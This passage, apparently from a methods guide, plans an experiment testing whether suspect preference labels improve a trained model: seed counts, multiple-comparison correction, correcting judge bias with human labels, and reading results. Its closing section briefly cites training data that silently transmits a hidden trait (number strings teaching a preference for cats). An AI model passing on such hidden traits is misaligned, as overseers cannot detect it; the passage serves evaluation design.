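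*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) repeated each of 36 coding tasks 13 times, and the divisor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 depending on the model and the outcome. At 12.4, the 468 repetitions gave as much information as about 38 independent ones, barely more than the number of tasks.

### How many runs

These calculations apply to particular trained models, but the team wants to know about the labels, and two runs on the same labels can differ a good deal. Each arm therefore needs more than three seeds. Suppose each arm has three, and all three runs in one arm beat all three in another. If the labels made no difference, there would be 20 equally likely ways to divide the six ranks between the arms. Two of them would separate the arms completely, so the p-value is 10%. With four seeds per arm it is 2.9%, and with five it is 0.8%.

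The team should plan on five seeds per arm because it will make several comparisons. Five arms form ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. It is better to name four main comparisons in advance, between the suspect arm and each of the others, and apply Holm's correction. This compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first comparison that fails. The smallest p-value this test can produce is above 0.05/4 (1.25%) with four seeds per arm and below it with five. If the team looks at all ten pairs, the correction has to cover all ten, as it does in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models.

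Adding seeds usually helps more than adding prompts. Suppose the true win rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the team evaluates five runs per arm on 1,000 prompts each. Two arms then have to differ by about 4.9 points to reach significance in a standard t-test, before any correction. Quadrupling the prompts would lower that threshold only to 4.5, while doubling the seeds would lower it to 3.2.

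### Correcting the judge with human labels

A language-model judge can score thousands of responses, and people can label a small random sample of them to measure its bias. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare several ways of using such a sample. The simplest, prediction-powered inference, subtracts the judge's average error from its win rate:

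$$\text{corrected win rate} = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here p̂ is the judge's win rate for the trained model on the prompts without human labels, and m is the number of prompts with human labels. Ŷ is 1 if the judge prefers the trained model's response and 0 otherwise, and Y is defined the same way for the human rater.

Suppose the judge gives the trained model a win rate of 58% on 800 prompts. On another 200 prompts, the judge picks the trained model 59% of the time and people pick it 51% of the time, and the two disagree on 20% of the pairs. The judge therefore overstates the win rate by 8 points on those 200 prompts, and subtracting this from 58% gives a corrected win rate of 50%.

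| Method | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (800 prompts) | 58% | ±3.4 points |
| People alone (200 prompts) | 51% | ±6.9 points |
| Simple correction | 50% | ±7.0 points |
| Tuned correction | 50.5% | ±5.8 points |

The judge alone would have reported a clear improvement that isn't there. The simple correction removes the bias but is slightly less precise than ignoring the judge altogether. The tuned version starts from the human win rate and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's two averages:

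$$\bar Y + \lambda\,(0.58 - 0.59)$$

where Ȳ is 0.51. The best λ depends on how closely the judge tracks people, and in this example it is 0.49.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for what the judge adds. If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, and N is the total number of prompts, m human labels are worth

$$\frac{m}{1 - r^2\,(1 - m/N)}$$

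In the example, r² is 0.37, so the 200 labels are equivalent to about 283. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. The example judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs, about as often as many of the judges on MT-Bench did, so a typical judge is only just worth using.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer an older correction from medical testing. Let q₁ be the chance that the judge is right when people prefer the trained model's response, and q₀ the chance that it is right when they prefer the other one. Then

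$$\text{corrected win rate} = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example q₁ is 0.88 and q₀ is 0.71, which gives 49%. With this method, human labels from one dataset can correct results on another with a different true win rate, as long as q₀ and q₁ stay the same. But they probably differ between the five arms. If the judge is biased towards long responses and the surface arm's responses are longer, the judge will wrongly favour that arm more often.

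This older correction is also less precise than prediction-powered inference, which Chen and colleagues prove has a smaller variance in large samples. When the true win rate is near 50%, the older correction improves on using the same human labels directly only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. On Chatbot Arena data, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough.

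The team should therefore collect human labels in every arm, on the same randomly chosen prompts, and use the tuned correction. Arawjo advises at least 30 labels per arm, but more are needed here. Even with 200 per arm, or 1,000 in total, two arms' corrected win rates would have to differ by about 8 points for the team to tell them apart if it treated them as independent. Anyone who adjusts the judge's instructions has to use other data, since a judge tuned to the labelled prompts will seem more accurate than it is.

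A judge's scores may still need correcting even when they agree closely with human scores. In a simulation by Arawjo, a new system prompt improved a model's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but shortened it, and the judge gave longer feedback higher scores. The judge's scores showed no improvement (−0.08 points), despite their close agreement with human scores. Correcting them with 15 human labels per version gave an estimated gain of 1.43 points.

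Adding judges doesn't solve the problem either. Arawjo had six models from six providers score 860 student essays on four topics. The models' average scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained human raters' scores did not (p = 0.47). After correction with 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When the correction was repeated 300 times with different human-scored essays, the test gave a significant result 5% of the time, about what chance would produce.

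### Reading the results

Except where noted, the patterns in this table are based on equal KL divergence and corrected win rates. "Gains" means an arm beats the starting model.

| Pattern | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Best and suspect gain, shuffled and surface don't, reversed gets worse | The suspect labels carry real information about quality |
| Suspect and shuffled gain equally | The training helped, and the suspect labels added nothing detectable |
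| Suspect and surface gain equally in win rate, and neither gains on checkable tasks | The suspect labels may teach little beyond the surface feature |
| Suspect and reversed both beat shuffled | Something other than the direction of the labels helped |
| Best gains, suspect does worse than shuffled, and accuracy on the suspect labels rises | The suspect labels are a poor signal, and the model has learned them |
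| The judge's raw win rate rises but the corrected one doesn't | The judge is biased towards what the labels taught |
| Best and suspect both gain at low KL divergence and get worse at high | Over-optimization, which may have nothing to do with bad labels |
| Win rate rises and scores on checkable tasks fall | A trade-off, whose value depends on what the model is for |
| Suspect has high accuracy on its own labels and low accuracy on trusted ones, with no clear change in win rate | The labels are faulty, but their effect on the writing is unsettled |
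| Best doesn't gain | Nothing about the suspect labels |
| Runs within an arm differ as much as the arms do | Nothing, without more seeds |
| Suspect and best don't differ significantly | Nothing, unless the interval is narrow |

In this table, preference accuracy on an arm's own labels is never enough to distinguish a poor training signal from real improvement. It shows only whether the model learned those labels. This is still worth knowing, because if accuracy stays near 50% in the suspect arm, the labels may be inconsistent or the training too short, and a flat win rate is to be expected.

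To conclude that two arms gain equally, the team has to rule out any difference large enough to matter. With the variation between seeds assumed above, five seeds leave an interval of about ±4.9 points around the measured difference. That is enough to show that the suspect labels are much worse than the best ones, but not that the two are interchangeable. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about a dozen seeds per arm.

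### Faults the experiment would miss

Correcting a judge with human labels only brings it closer to the preferences of the people who supplied them. If those people approve of invented evidence stated confidently, and the trusted labels and the judge's scores also favour it, it will appear to be an improvement in every comparison except those on checkable tasks. Using a different judge or more raters of the same kind wouldn't help.

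The labels can also teach the model something nobody thinks to test. The strings of numbers in the experiment by Magistrali and colleagues had no visible connection to cats, and a team that evaluated the student on mathematics and helpfulness would have had no reason to ask about animals. Rare faults are hard to find even when the team knows what to look for. If none of 1,000 responses shows a fault, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 per million conversations.

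Some effects appear only in larger models. Wang found that training on real predictions did no harm in the household simulation at 4 billion parameters. At 8 billion, two of three runs with the same method collapsed, while the third gave the best result of any run with real predictions. None of the runs with meaningless predictions collapsed. An experiment at 4 billion parameters alone would have missed the collapses, and one with a single seed at 8 billion might have missed them too.
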